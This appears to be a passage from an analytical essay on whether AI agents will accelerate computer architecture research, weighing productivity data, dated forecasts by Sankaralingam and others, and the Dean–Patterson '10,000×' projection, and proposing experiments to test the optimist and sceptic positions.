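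Sankaralingam suggests shortening the loop by making chips on an older process. Tape-out takes 3 to 4 months on a 12-nanometre process, compared with 6 to 9 on a 3-nanometre one. Moving from the older process to the newer one speeds up language models by at most 2.9 times, so a company that could get a larger speedup from better design might do well to stay on the older process and iterate twice as often.

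### Where the work piles up

If AI speeds up only some steps, measures closer to the final result should show smaller gains. Figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected in 2026 fit this pattern:

| Measure | Reported change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic, 2024 to mid-2026 | about 8 times |
| Productivity of Anthropic staff, by their own estimate | about 4 times |
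| Productivity of technical workers, by their own estimate in a METR survey | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Productivity and employment at firms over three years, in a survey of more than 5,000 executives | no effect at nine in ten |

The rows cover different people, and the executives described ordinary companies, most of which had adopted AI recently. But the first two rows come from the same company, where the amount of code rose twice as much as productivity. Some of the extra code may be worth less, and people may be spending more time on review, as Chen and Stratton found at other software firms.

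OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. With a fixed budget, running more agents leaves less computing for experiments. OpenAI evidently thought this a worthwhile use of its computing, which is some evidence that agents' labour had become more valuable.

AI agents have made less progress on work that is hard to check. In AI companies' own reports from 2026, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but solved few complex debugging problems. Designing a cache policy is like the optimisation problems, while finding out that Policy12 was losing writes is like the debugging problems.

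### Predictions with dates

In April 2026 Sankaralingam predicted that purely human-driven architecture research would be obsolete within two years, like human chess players competing against engines. The deadline is therefore April 2028. The paper also gives ten more specific predictions with probabilities, and says that by 2030 it should be clear whether the thesis was right. These are the most relevant ones:

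| Prediction | Probability | Deadline | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of new architecture papers get their central idea from machine-learning search or learned models | 70% | April 2028 | AI papers on hardware are multiplying, but their share is unclear |
| A paper automates everything from workload to tape-out, with a new architectural idea | 65% | April 2028 | Design Conductor reached a finished layout, with a conventional processor |
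| Most architecture papers concern evaluation, goals and constraints | 60% | by 2030 | too early to tell |
| At least one major chip company replaces its architecture teams with AI groups | 50% | by 2030 | too early to tell |
| The best AI inference chips per dollar come from automated design | 65% | by 2030 | OpenAI's Jalapeño used AI for parts of its design |
| Automated designs win by more than 2 times | 55% | by 2030 | agents have gained a few percent on mature components |

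For the first row, Reddi's post for SIGARCH cites a survey of more than 7,800 papers on AI for computer systems. Between 2017 and 2025, the number of papers per year grew 43-fold in the survey's hardware category and 60-fold in its chip-design category. Both categories started small, so they could still be a minority of papers. Sankaralingam also warns that researchers may not disclose that an idea came from AI, which would make the prediction hard to score.

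The last two probabilities, 65% that automated designs win and 55% that they win by more than a factor of 2, are surprisingly close. Together they imply an 85% chance (55/65) that automated designs, if they win, do so by more than a factor of 2. Agents have not come near that margin on any strong existing processor component. AI accelerators are younger and more varied than caches, so larger gains are possible, but 85% seems too high.

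The main prediction doesn't include a probability, and the word "purely" makes it easier to fulfil. If every architect uses a coding assistant by 2028, purely human research will have disappeared, even if people still come up with all the ideas. The comparison with chess sets a much higher standard. Engines beat the best players almost every time, whereas ArchAgent v2 beat BertiGO by 0.3% overall and lost to it on four cores. Reddi also points out that AlphaZero, the program in the paper's title, learned Go under fixed rules, while an architecture agent may be able to change the rules and the score as well as its strategy.

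Jeff Dean and David Patterson, a computer architect at Berkeley and Google, have projected a "10,000× future" from gains that multiply together, including one from AI that automates hardware design. According to Computer Architecture Today, the projection came out of a dinner on 16 April 2026 where 20 researchers and industry leaders discussed what computer systems will look like in 2035.

A 10,000-fold improvement in nine years requires growth of about 2.8 times a year. If transistor counts doubled every two years, as they used to, that would supply a factor of about 23, and other sources would have to supply the remaining factor of more than 400. If automated design had to supply a factor of 10, it would take about 231 successive gains of 1%, or 47 gains of 5%. Small improvements to existing components probably can't add up to that, so agents would have to find new kinds of design or fit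 hardware and software together much more closely for the projection to hold. It is too early to judge the total improvement, but at 2.8 times a year, a shortfall should be visible within a few years.

### What optimists and sceptics should expect to see

Optimists can reasonably say that the existing measurements are out of date and too narrow. The 3-to-5-times estimate comes from Gemini 2.5 models, and the agent worked on one of the most studied components in a processor. It gained far more in fewer days on Google's traces, where architects had done less work. Sankaralingam estimates that a company seriously considers only 50 to 100 structurally different designs per generation, so most possible designs remain untried. Many past breakthroughs also came from applying an idea from another field. Out-of-order execution, for example, borrowed from how compilers schedule instructions. A model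 that has read about every field may be better at this than a specialist. And because agents cost little to run, they can work on hundreds of components that no one has time for.

Sceptics can accept all of this and still expect modest acceleration. The agents' best-documented gains are small, come mostly from combining known parts, and shrink when compared with the best human designs. The gains also depend on simulators, whose speed has improved much less than the models have, and they have to survive verification and manufacture before anyone's programs run faster. If labour is a weak substitute for computing power, better models will soon stop helping, because a laboratory with a hundred times the labour and the same cluster would do at most about twice as much research. Sceptics can also point to 50 years in which chip companies kept adding researchers just to maintain the same pace.

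The two sides predict different results from an experiment that a university group could run. The group would give ten times as many agents the same cluster and compare research output, measured by gains on held-out programs, after a fixed time. If output more than quadruples, labour can replace simulation and the optimists are probably right about the next few years. If it less than doubles, faster simulators matter more than better agents.

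Over a longer period, the best score on a fixed set of programs would be more informative. At the historical pace, cache policies should improve by about 0.4 points between 2026 and 2028. A gain of 2 points that other groups confirmed on new programs would favour the optimists, particularly if progress on prefetchers and branch predictors also sped up. Sceptics would expect agents to produce a burst of designs for each component, after which scores would level off while the number of candidates kept growing.
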